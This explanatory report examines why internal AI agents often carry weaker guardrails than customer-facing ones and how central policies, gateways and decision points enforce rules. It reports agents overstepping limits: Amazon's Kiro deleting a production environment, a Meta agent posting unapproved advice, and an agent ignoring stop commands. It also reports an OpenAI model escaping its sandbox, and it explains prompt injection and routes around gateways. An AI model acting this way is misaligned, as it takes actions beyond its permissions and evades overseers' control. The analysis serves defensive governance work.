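# Uneven guardrails on public-facing and internal AI agents, and how central policy templates address them

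## Agents, guardrails and the places where a rule can be enforced

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions in several steps towards a goal. Large organisations now run many agents, some to answer customers and others to write code, reconcile accounts or clear backlogs for their own staff. The term guardrail loosely covers any rule or check that limits what an agent says or does, and the guardrails on customer-facing agents do not always cover internal ones. One proposed remedy is a central policy, which an administrator writes once, often as a policy template (a reusable set of rules that can apply to many agents). The policy sets a floor, a minimum that no team should weaken. How far this makes guardrails more even depends largely on where in the system each rule takes effect.

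Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that agents are hard to govern because the language model determines which actions to take, in what order and how many, while the agent is running. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can differ. A rule therefore has to deal with an agent's actions as they come up, whereas an engineer could read the steps of an older automated workflow from its program. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stress a related feature, which is that agents can decide and act with limited human supervision.

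### How a tool call becomes a refund

A language model only produces output such as text. For that output to move money, other software has to act on it, and the request that the model generates for this purpose is a tool call. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers that gives refunds for lost orders as one example, breaks the exchange into five steps. For a refund they run as follows:

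1. The application sends the model the customer's message and a list of tools. Each entry has a name, say `issue_refund`, a description, and the arguments that the tool takes.
2. The model returns a tool call: `issue_refund`, order 1234, 80 dollars. No money has moved yet.
3. The application reads the call and runs the code that contacts the payment system.
4. The application sends the result back to the model.
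5. The model produces a reply to the customer, or another tool call.

Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* describes the same division of labour, in which the developer's code, never the model, runs the function. A check that can stop a refund therefore has to run after the model requests the refund and before the payment is made. OpenAI also advises developers to design tools so that the model doesn't fill in arguments the application already knows. If the customer has picked an order from a menu, the refund function should have no order number for the model to fill in. The code should supply it, so that the model cannot choose the wrong order.

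### One refund tool, two agents

A retailer might run two agents. A refund assistant answers customers in the website's chat window, and an operations agent does jobs for warehouse and finance staff, such as clearing the week's lost parcels. Both agents call the same `issue_refund` tool, which pays from one account.

*trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of automated graders for agents, offers a realistic model for the retailer's rules. Its refund agent has eight rules, including that it must verify the customer before acting on an order, refund exactly the amount that an eligibility check authorised, and tell the customer only what the records support. In our example, the retailer also requires a person to approve any refund above 500 dollars.

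The refund assistant is a public-facing agent because people outside the organisation can address it directly. The operations agent is an internal agent because only the organisation's staff and its own systems use it. These labels describe who can talk to an agent, but not whom its actions affect or whose words reach the model. If the operations agent misreads a spreadsheet column, customers go without their money or receive somebody else's, just as they would after a mistake by the refund assistant, and a single job may cover hundreds of orders. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that opens a support ticket, finds instructions planted by an attacker, and follows them. An operations agent that reads tickets is exposed to the same attack, even though no customer can start a conversation with it.

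Companies have both public-facing and internal agents, and some agents are hard to place in either group. Walmart's *All in on Agents* describes four main agents: Sparky for shoppers, Marty for suppliers, sellers and advertisers, and one each for employees and developers. Marty counts as public-facing here, although the outsiders who use it are business partners rather than shoppers. An internal agent can also become public-facing without any change to its code. One task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) places a company's support bot in a Slack channel shared with a customer. If staff had been using the bot in a private channel, inviting the customer in would make it public-facing.

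### Five places for a rule

The retailer could put its 500-dollar ceiling in any of five places, though not all of them suit it.

| Place | What is open to inspection there | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | The conversation and every record the agent has fetched into it | The team that writes the agent's prompt |
| A filter on inputs and outputs | The wording of messages to and from the model | Whoever holds the filter's settings |
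| The application's code | The tool's name, the order number, the amount, and the history of the session | The agent's developers, by releasing new code |
| A gateway before the tools | The contents of each request that passes through it | The team that runs the gateway, for every agent behind it |
| The operating system | Files, running programs and network addresses, but not the tool or the session | The administrator of the machine |

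Instructions can take the most context into account, but they are the weakest means of enforcement. A sentence in the prompt makes a forbidden refund less likely, but it can't block the call if the model produces it anyway. Compliance varies widely with the model and with where the rule is written. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested 12 models on realistic office work and found that agents broke 4.7% of the rules that a user stated directly and 32.2% of the rules in documents. Six of the models broke 50 to 66% of the document rules, while the other six broke 0.5 to 6.2%. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) reported better results for customer-record work, where 91.2% of 2,640 runs under policy constraints passed every check for forbidden actions, and most failures came from unfinished work. About one run in eleven still included something forbidden, which matters for a tool that pays out money.

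Models also fail in ways that a clearer prompt may not fix. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of work under long policy documents, found that some agents ran the check a rule required and then acted against its result. In a transcript from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the operator had told a support agent to put customers through a retention script before any refund. The model mistook this instruction for an attack and skipped it, yet in the same reply it escalated an $899 refund because its own authority ended at $500. This is only one run, but the operator could not have predicted from the prompt which of the two rules the model would follow.

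A filter examines the text going into or coming out of the model. Krantz and Jonker (2025), in *What are AI guardrails?*, describe classifiers that scan messages sentence by sentence for abuse, personal data or attempts at manipulation, then block the passage or replace it with a notice. The organisation sets the threshold, and a stricter one flags more harmless text. Such a filter suits rules about what an agent may say, but it is a poor fit for the refund ceiling because, as *AgentGuardian* (2026) points out, prompt-level filters of this kind work on text and do not control access to tools. A filter that examines one message at a time also lacks the history, so it can find a card number in an email but cannot detect that the agent wrote the email after opening a restricted file.

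In the application's code, the ceiling becomes a condition that the program tests before step 3. The bluntest version leaves the refund tool off an agent's list, while a finer one compares the call with the records. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that stores each record it fetches in a structured ledger and tests every proposed change against hand-written conditions, 12 of them for retail. For instance, the order must belong to the customer, and a refund must go to a payment method already on record. If a test fails, the system either sends the call back to the model with the reason or blocks it. With the model Kimi K2.5, success on retail tasks rose from 57.5% to 70.6%, but success on telecoms tasks fell from 90.8% to 76.5%. The other two models in that comparison also gained in retail and lost in telecoms. The retail gain comes from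 the ledger and the tests together, so it does not show how much the tests alone contribute.

The drawback of application code is that each agent needs its own copy of the condition. The retailer's two agents have separate programs, probably from two teams. Kaptein and colleagues object that nobody can audit or update a check inside an agent independently of that agent, and that an agent able to write code might write code that bypasses the check. *Policy-as-Code for Agents*, a practitioner's post on tianpan.co, adds that when a refund rule comes to depend on the order's age, the amount and the user's permissions, developers scatter the conditions through the code, and six months later they cannot find every place that needs changing.

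A gateway is a server that can check agents' requests to tools or models as they pass through it. The retailer would set the refund ceiling there once, and a change would apply to both agents on the same day, provided that both send their refunds through the gateway. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) examined how often that condition fails. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and determined which of them each kind of control can check. A plain gateway for web-based tool servers checks only one path for certain. It misses tools that run as local programs on the agent's machine and connections that the agent's code opens itself. Five of the paths, including jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler, escape every control above the operating system's kernel. For example, the operations agent could write and schedule a script that calls the payment service,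 and the gateway would receive no request to check. These findings come mostly from analysis. The team ran only four of the paths on live systems, and those results agreed with the analysis.

An agent can still report that a call succeeded after the gateway has blocked it. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* tests for this error in its Slack task, where the gateway blocks the bot's message and the bot fails if it says the message was sent. A refund assistant could make the same error and leave a customer waiting for a refund that the gateway had blocked.

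The operating system is the lowest of the five places. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that operating-system rules are written in formal languages and that the program they control cannot influence them. In principle, the operating system covers 13 of the 15 paths. But a refund appears there only as a connection to some address, with no amount attached, so the refund ceiling cannot be enforced at this level. The operating system can still restrict the agent to connecting only to the gateway, which closes off one way around it. Coverage is also smaller in practice. *ActPlane* (2026), a system of this type, resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many policy violations as the alternatives in its developers' benchmark, largely by catching commands that checks on tool calls miss. When Toyoda and colleagues ran ActPlane on their own set of 15 actions, it checked seven and missed eight, including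 all seven of the tool calls. The two results are compatible because ActPlane catches what its hooks into the operating system cover, and those hooks did not cover tool calls.

### Deciding and enforcing

Checking a request involves deciding whether the rules allow it and blocking it if they do not. NIST's *Glossary* defines a separate component for each job. A policy decision point "computes access decisions by evaluating the applicable policies", and a policy enforcement point applies those decisions when somebody requests a protected resource. In the retailer's case, the gateway could be the enforcement point, and a separate service that holds the 500-dollar rule could be the decision point.

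*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardises the messages between an enforcement point and a decision point. The enforcement point sends a subject, an action, a resource and, if useful, some context. For a large refund, the subject might be the operations agent, the action "issue refund" with an amount of 900 dollars, the resource order 1234, and the context the time of day. The decision point returns true or false. If the answer is false, the request must not go forward, though the response may include a reason or a requirement for stronger proof of identity. The standard does not specify a language for the rules. Many organisations use policy as code, meaning rules in a formal language such as Rego or Cedar that a program evaluates and that engineers keep under version control and test like software.

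Separating decisions from enforcement makes a single central policy feasible, because one decision point can serve many enforcement points. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tests this on Oathpost, a system Shaw built. Oathpost can intercept an agent's action inside the agent's code, at a gateway, at a web proxy, or in a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. Wherever two of these could send the same request to the decision point, the decisions matched in all 1,865 comparisons per run. But the decision point has only the information that the enforcement point sends. If the gateway omits the amount, even a well-written rule about amounts can't be applied.

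### Three kinds of unevenness

The guardrails on a retailer's two agents may differ in their rules, coverage or exceptions. Comparing the written policies reveals only differences in the rules.

Guardrails are uneven in the simplest way when two agents have different rules. The refund assistant has a limit of 500 dollars, while the operations agent has a limit of 5,000 or none. This may be an oversight, but it may also be sensible if finance staff have already approved the refunds that the operations agent processes. An auditor would have to ask whether they have before calling the difference a gap.

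Two agents can have the same rules but different coverage, so that a smaller share of one agent's actions passes an enforcement point. The assistant can issue refunds only through the gateway, while the operations agent can also run scripts. Coverage can also fail when a request does reach the decision point. In Oathpost, if a request has no destination, the decision point treats a rule that restricts destinations as not applicable and allows the call. Shaw notes that such a rule therefore gives an operator no control over destinations at a gateway that doesn't supply them. The decision log does show that the rule never applied.

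Exceptions are harder to notice because the rules and coverage both match, but a setting elsewhere suspends enforcement. Oathpost has two such settings for each role. In observe mode, the decision point evaluates the policy and logs its verdict, but the action goes ahead. Operators use this mode to test a policy without disrupting work. If the retailer enforced the ceiling on the assistant but left the operations agent in observe mode, the decision point would log a denial for a 900-dollar refund by the operations agent, but the customer would still receive the money. The other setting determines whether a request is blocked (failing closed) or allowed (failing open) when no usable decision arrives. Oathpost fails open by default, even for roles in enforce mode.

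Shaw found that a single large number could trigger that default. The hook for coding agents could not process whole numbers of 2<sup>53</sup> (about nine quadrillion) or more, so a call with such a number among its arguments never reached the decision point. The call was refused if the role was set to fail closed, but for a role left on the default, the hook returned no decision and the coding agent's own permission settings determined whether the call ran. Shaw reports this for one early version of one product, but any agent that chose its own arguments could have triggered it.

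## Why public-facing agents tend to be controlled first

Companies tend to put controls on public-facing agents first, partly because a customer misled by an agent may have a loss, a screenshot as evidence and somewhere to complain. An employee who gets the same wrong answer from an internal agent may just ask a colleague. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how pressure for controls arises even over less than a thousand dollars.

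### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. While looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website that day, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could get the reduced rate if they submitted a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the reply linked to Air Canada's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full fare, for 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars, applied for the discount on 17 November, and was still writing to the airline about it in February.

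Air Canada's main defence was that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. It also pointed to the correct information on the linked page and to terms in its tariff, though it never gave the tribunal a copy of those terms. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, rejected these arguments. Rivers called the main defence "a remarkable submission" because it in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers considered the chatbot just a part of the website and held the airline responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada also had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its site against another.

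Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was misleading, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and Moffatt lost money as a result. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between the full fares and what the bereavement fares would have cost, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02. (The two ticket prices add up to ten dollars more than the total Rivers used, so the damages look ten dollars short.)

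The pressure for controls comes mainly from the element of negligence, because a company must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate. Testing a chatbot against the fare rules, or blocking it from making promises about refunds, gives the company some evidence of care. Air Canada offered none, and did not even tell the tribunal what kind of software the chatbot was. Saving $812 would not by itself justify building a control system, but a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to every customer who asks the same question. The airline also responded late. Moffatt emailed the screenshot on 5 February 2023, and three days later a representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

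The case is a limited guide to agents because, as far as the decision shows, the chatbot did nothing beyond giving information, and a small-claims ruling does not bind other courts. Still, the reasoning extends easily to a refund assistant that promises money the company won't pay, and it may extend to internal agents. Suppose a clerk at the retailer from the previous section asks the operations agent about the refund policy and emails its wrong answer to a customer. The customer could bring much the same claim, because the retailer made the statement whichever software produced it. But the customer would see only an email from a clerk, and the retailer might blame the clerk and leave the agent as it was. So a company could be liable for an internal agent's mistakes, but it would be under less pressure to fix the agent.

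### What the law requires for internal use

Legislation also covers internal use. The table lists the duties in the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) that bear on it most directly, with their dates as of December 2026.

| Duty | Who must comply | Reach over internal agents | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI (AI Act, Article 50) | Providers | Yes, unless the AI is obvious to the staff who use it | 2 August 2026 |
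| Support the AI literacy of staff (AI Act, Article 4) | Providers and deployers | Yes | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Human oversight, logs and notice to workers for high-risk systems (AI Act, Article 26) | Deployers | Yes, if the system's purpose is high-risk | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| Manage catastrophic risk from internal use (SB 53) | The largest AI developers | Only their own use of their own most powerful models | 1 January 2026 |

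Keeping an agent internal does not exempt a company from the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. "Putting into service" includes supplying the system for one's own use. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its authority. If the retailer built its operations agent in-house, it would therefore be both provider and deployer, even if no outsider used the agent. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) illustrate this with an in-house chatbot.

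The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI applies mostly to public-facing agents. It does not apply where the AI is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the example of an assistant for trained, AI-literate staff who know that they are using AI for internal work such as personnel matters or IT support. Helpdesk chatbots do need the notice, because users may take their replies for a person's. Systems that only exchange messages with other machines are outside the duty. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, so a company has good reason to deal with its customer chatbot first. But a notice is a weak guardrail, because it tells customers what they are talking to without limiting what the agent can refund.

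This boundary differs slightly from the one between public-facing and internal agents. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the duty covers any agent that can interact with people while carrying out a task, such as managing correspondence. The operations agent must identify itself as AI if it emails customers about their lost parcels, unless a clerk properly reviews the draft and sends it. If a provider cannot tell in advance whom an agent will contact, the Commission wants the agent to disclose that it is AI whenever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

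The rules for high-risk systems come closer to guardrails on what an agent does. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system on them. Classification depends on the system's purpose, regardless of who can talk to it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes employment, education and credit assessment among the high-risk uses. An internal agent that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk, while an agent that refunds lost parcels probably would not.

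These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the same day as the duty to tell people about AI, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For 16 months, a European company must label its customer chatbot but has no duty under Article 26 to oversee an internal agent that screens job applicants. The gap may last longer for agents already in use, because a high-risk system that a private company puts into service before the new date stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. National law can fill some of the gap. Article 2(11), as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets member states keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers.

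The same regulation weakened the duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, but now they have to take measures that support literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. However, the exception for staff assistants depends on staff being trained and AI-literate, so a company that relies on it still has to show that its staff are both.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers a much smaller group. Its duties on internal use apply only to developers that have annual revenue above 500 million dollars and have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A retailer that uses such a model has no duties under the law. When a developer "deploys" a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party, it must publish a transparency report that includes a summary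 of its risk assessments. For internal use, the developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. But it sends summaries of the actual assessments confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the removal of internal-use assessments from the public disclosures among the changes to the bill.

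SB 53 also sets a very high threshold for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. An internal agent could leak a customer database or delete a month of orders and still fall far below that threshold. The law may change. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes an executive order of September 2026 that asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors and wider incident reporting. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after its own models escaped testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

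### The argument that internal agents end up less guarded

Law and liability are part of a broader argument that internal agents have weaker guardrails than their powers call for. Its four premises are that companies add controls where harm is visible, that they assume their staff are trustworthy, that internal agents get wider access, and that internal and public-facing agents are built by separate teams.

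Air Canada's chatbot is a small example of a control following visible harm. But companies can see internal harm too, and they often pay for it directly. If the retailer's operations agent refunds 300 orders by mistake, the money comes from the retailer's own account, and the finance department will probably notice when it reconciles the month. Amazon and Meta have both had incidents involving internal agents. Self-interest alone might lead a company to guard an agent that pays out money before one that answers questions. Internal harm is more likely to go unnoticed when it affects people who never see the agent. If the operations agent wrongly closes a customer's valid claim, the customer receives a standard rejection, and neither the customer nor the finance department has much reason to look further.

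Employers have good reasons to presume that staff are trustworthy. Employees sign in under their own names, and their employer can log their requests, discipline them or withdraw their access. A website visitor may be anonymous and may be trying to get a refund by deception. It seems reasonable to check visitors' requests more strictly than employees' requests.

But the operations agent also reads tickets and emails, where an attacker can plant instructions. Suppose an honest clerk asks it to clear the day's tickets, and it follows a planted instruction to send a refund to a new card. The log will show the clerk's name beside a payment the clerk knew nothing about. Logging helps the retailer reconstruct the fraud afterwards, but it doesn't stop the payment. A check that refunds go only to a payment method on record would stop it, however trustworthy the clerk was. Knowing who the user is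 justifies fewer checks on what that user may ask for, but not on what the agent does after reading a stranger's text.

Internal agents get wider access because of the work companies give them. The refund assistant needs one customer's orders at a time, whereas the operations agent needs everybody's. Companies can limit this access, as they have long done with employee accounts. The retailer could restrict the operations agent to lost-parcel orders from the past week, or to the permissions of the clerk who started the job, and the premise of wider access would then no longer hold. Without such restrictions, identical rules protect the retailer less well against the operations agent's mistakes than against the assistant's. Under the 500-dollar ceiling, an assistant that is fooled once may pay out 400 dollars without approval. If the operations agent misreads a file and pays 400 dollars on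 each of 300 orders, every payment passes the same check and the retailer loses 120,000 dollars. A limit on the total per job would address this, but a team that copied the assistant's rules would not have one.

Guardrails differ because separate teams build the agents, but this doesn't explain why the internal ones tend to be weaker. A security team might well make its own internal agent stricter than the marketing team's chatbot. Separation explains weaker internal guardrails only in combination with the other premises. For example, if the website team has had a complaint and a visit from the lawyers while the warehouse team has had neither, their separation keeps the warehouse team from learning what the website team learned.

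Joe Logan, chief information officer of the software company iManage, argues in TechRadar's *Govern AI agents before they go rogue* that organisations should define guardrails separately for each agent and task. Logan says one broad set of limits across an organisation will restrict some useful work too much and some risky work too little. This is a strong argument against identical rules, and there are other reasons for deliberate differences. It is weaker against a shared minimum set of rules, because each team can still add its own limits.

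The argument is therefore strongest for internal agents that read text from outsiders, have access to many people's records, and can harm people who don't know the agents exist. It is weak for an assistant that only searches the staff handbook. A company that limits its chatbot to quoting opening hours but requires two approvals for every internal payment will have the opposite pattern for good reasons.

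### Measuring unequal coverage

The four premises suggest the direction of the difference but not its size. To measure it, a company would have to work out each agent's coverage, which is hard because it includes counting the actions that no enforcement point checked. Suppose that the retailer's two agents each issue 1,500 refunds in a month. The assistant sends all of them through the gateway, while the operations agent sends 1,000 and pays the other 500 with a script. Coverage is 100% for the assistant and 67% for the operations agent, but the gateway's log will show that the gateway checked every request it received from either agent. The retailer can find the missing 500 by comparing the log with the payment company's record of refunds. If the agent had only read customers' files, the retailer may have no second record to compare.

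A company also has to know which agents it has. Logan writes in TechRadar that few organisations can say with confidence how many agents are running, what each is allowed to access, or who is accountable for them. Logan gives no figures, and this is the opinion of one executive at a software company. If Logan is right, though, surveys would tend to overstate how many internal agents are under central control. A manager who reports that 80% of the company's internal agents are controlled may be leaving out those that nobody registered. Unregistered agents are more likely to be internal, because a public-facing agent has to appear somewhere that outsiders can find it. This problem is separate from any interest that a vendor of controls might have in a survey's result. Logan recommends counting agents from the underlying models' logs, which would pick up unreported agents if they used a model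 whose logs the company could read.

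## Internal agents at Amazon, Meta and OpenAI

Incidents at Amazon, Meta and OpenAI help explain how internal agents come to do harm, which a company could not learn just by counting the agents that run outside central control. Three cases can't establish how often internal agents fail, and the press probably hears only about the more serious failures. But enough is known about each case to ask which rule was missing, whether a public-facing agent would have had it, and whether a central policy would have prevented the harm.

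### Amazon's Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, stopped working for some customers for 13 hours. Two months later, the Financial Times linked the failure to an internal agent, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarizes the newspaper's account, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the software and settings on which the service ran.

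Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job). The company said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless the user changes that setting.

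These accounts are largely compatible. The Financial Times described the action that took the service down, while Amazon explained why the action was possible. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment, but an ordinary script deletes only what its author tells it to delete, whereas Kiro itself chose deletion as the way to do its job. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. GeekWire points out that Amazon also sells Kiro to customers, which makes stories about outages caused by AI especially unwelcome. The Financial Times relied on anonymous sources.

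The dispute over a second incident is sharper. Amazon employees connected it with another of the company's tools, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. The two sides therefore agree that an event happened but disagree about where, and perhaps about its cause.

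### How an agent inherits its operator's permissions

According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. In both incidents, the engineers made changes without the second person's approval that AWS normally required. An approval step can disappear in this way without anyone abolishing it. Suppose the payment system of the retailer from the earlier sections lets senior clerks refund any amount, and the retailer relies on them to ask a colleague before going above 500 dollars.

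1. A senior clerk starts the operations agent, which runs under the clerk's login.
2. The agent generates a tool call for a refund of 900 dollars, and the application sends it to the payment system with that login.
3. The payment system checks the login, finds that this clerk may refund 900 dollars, and pays.

The payment system worked as designed even though no colleague had approved the refund, because the approval step existed only in the clerks' training. Training may be enough for people, who know the rule and would have to explain why they broke it. But the agent may never have had the rule in its instructions, and in the benchmarks described in the first section, some models often broke the rules they did have. The retailer could enforce the approval step by making the payment system wait for confirmation from a second login, which the agent doesn't have.

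Kiro's request for authorisation goes to the operator, the person trying to get the job done, who can also configure which actions need authorisation. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that some programmers let coding agents make more decisions alone, partly to save time. Even an operator who reads every request is only one person, so this check cannot replace a colleague's review.

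Amazon did not explain in its rebuttal which permission was wrong, or what happened to Kiro's request for authorisation. The engineer may have switched the requests off, which would be an exception to the usual rule, or may have approved the deletion without realising what it would do, which would be a mistake in applying the rule. In either case, the role allowed the deletion without a second person's approval.

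Instead of letting an agent inherit its operator's permissions, a company can give it its own identity with fewer permissions. The access system can then block the agent from things the engineer is allowed to do, and their actions can be told apart in the log. OpenAI's measures for running persistent agents include agent identity, automatic review and sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment. Separate identities take work because somebody has to decide what each agent needs. If the permissions are too narrow for the job, staff will be tempted to run the agent under their own login again. Agents can also pass authority to one another, which makes it even harder to tell whose permissions are in use.

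### What Amazon changed

After the December incident, Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. If the access system enforces the review, inherited permissions become less dangerous, because an agent running with an engineer's permissions also needs a reviewer's approval. The rule would also cover the manual mistakes that Amazon said could have had the same result, since it applies whether a person or an agent proposed the change.

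Peer review helps only if the reviewer examines the change. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says that Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro and closely tracked adoption. More use probably means more changes to review. An Amazon engineer anonymously told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they had in effect stopped reviewing code. This is one person's impression, but a mandatory review could easily become a formality in this way.

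In March 2026, Amazon held a meeting about a series of outages on its shopping website and app. Nolan reports that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause. It said its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have. Taken at face value, this explanation resembles the one Amazon gave for December, since in both cases a single error could do too much damage.

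The rule that failed in December required a second person's approval. A public-facing agent probably wouldn't have had that rule either, but it would hardly have needed it, because an assistant that answers customers' billing questions has no reason to hold a role that can delete the service's environment. In this case, narrow permissions would have protected customers better than any rule copied from a chatbot.

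A central policy might have prevented the interruption, depending on where AWS enforced it. If AWS already had a rule requiring a second approval, repeating it in a central document would have achieved little. Enforcing the rule in the access system for every change to production would probably have stopped the deletion. But a policy that applied only to registered agents could have missed Kiro, because its requests carried an engineer's permissions. Whoever ran the central policy would also have had to check the roles, since one wrong role can create an unintended exception.

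### Meta's Sev 1 incident

In March 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For nearly two hours, staff could access sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta classified the incident as "Sev 1", its second-highest level of severity. The Information broke the story, drawing on internal communications and an incident report.

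Meta confirmed the incident but said nobody had mishandled user data, and that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access or making data public. In The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton played down the agent's part: "The agent took no action aside from providing a response to a question." Clayton said the engineer who acted on the advice could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing other checks. The post was labeled as AI-generated, and Clayton said the employee knew it came from a bot.

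Clayton is right that the agent did not open the data to anyone, and a colleague could have posted the same bad advice with the same result. But posting on a forum is also an action, because the agent needed a tool call to do it and the post reached people who had not asked the agent anything. If a company counts only changes to its systems as actions, its approval rules will not cover messages, even ones that tell an engineer how to change a system.

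Clayton's defence partly resembles Air Canada's argument that Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page, but it is more persuasive. An engineer whose work affects access to user data can reasonably be expected to test a bot's advice, while a customer has little reason to doubt one part of an airline's website. Still, the label on the post did not prevent the harm, even if the employee had read and understood it.

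Two checks could have interrupted this sequence. One is a rule that the agent may not post until the engineer who started it approves the text. Meta could enforce it at a gateway that holds the post until the engineer confirms it. This would have stopped the agent from posting on its own, but it might not have prevented the harm. The Verge notes that it isn't clear whether the engineer planned to post the answer anyway. If the engineer did plan to, and found the advice plausible, they would have approved the post.

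Meta could also have required a second engineer or an automatic test to confirm who would gain access before the change that opened the data took effect. The bad advice would then have been much less likely to cause an exposure. A central policy for agents would not normally include this check, because it applies to what an employee does, but a policy on access to user data might. The check would also protect the company when bad advice came from a colleague or an outdated manual.

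Public-facing agents don't usually have a rule that staff must approve each reply either. Companies more often limit the subjects a customer chatbot can discuss, for instance to published policies on orders and refunds. Such a chatbot would probably have declined to advise on Meta's internal systems, but an engineering assistant with the same restriction would be useless. The Meta incident is therefore weak evidence that internal agents lack rules that public-facing ones have. It is better evidence that an agent without permission to change a system can still cause a harmful change if someone with that permission follows its advice.

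An incident the month before is more relevant to enforcement. Summer Yue, head of safety at Meta's AI division, said an agent from OpenClaw, an open-source platform, deleted emails despite clear instructions not to and ignored Yue's commands to stop. The rule against deleting emails existed only in the instructions. A mail tool with no delete function would have protected the emails however the model responded to the prompt.

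### OpenAI's pause in September and October 2026

OpenAI builds its own models, so its internal agents include research models that have not finished their safety training. On 20 September 2026, one of these models was working on a training task that involved searching for information, in an environment meant to keep it off the internet. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the model found a gap in the network filtering and used it to ask an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

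OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from that day until 1 October. It added blocks in two independent layers and planned to replace the model's training run with a new one. The direct harm seems to have been slight, since the model only asked a chatbot for help. But OpenAI had good reason to treat the gap as serious, because in July other models had broken out of an internal cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face. After that incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53.

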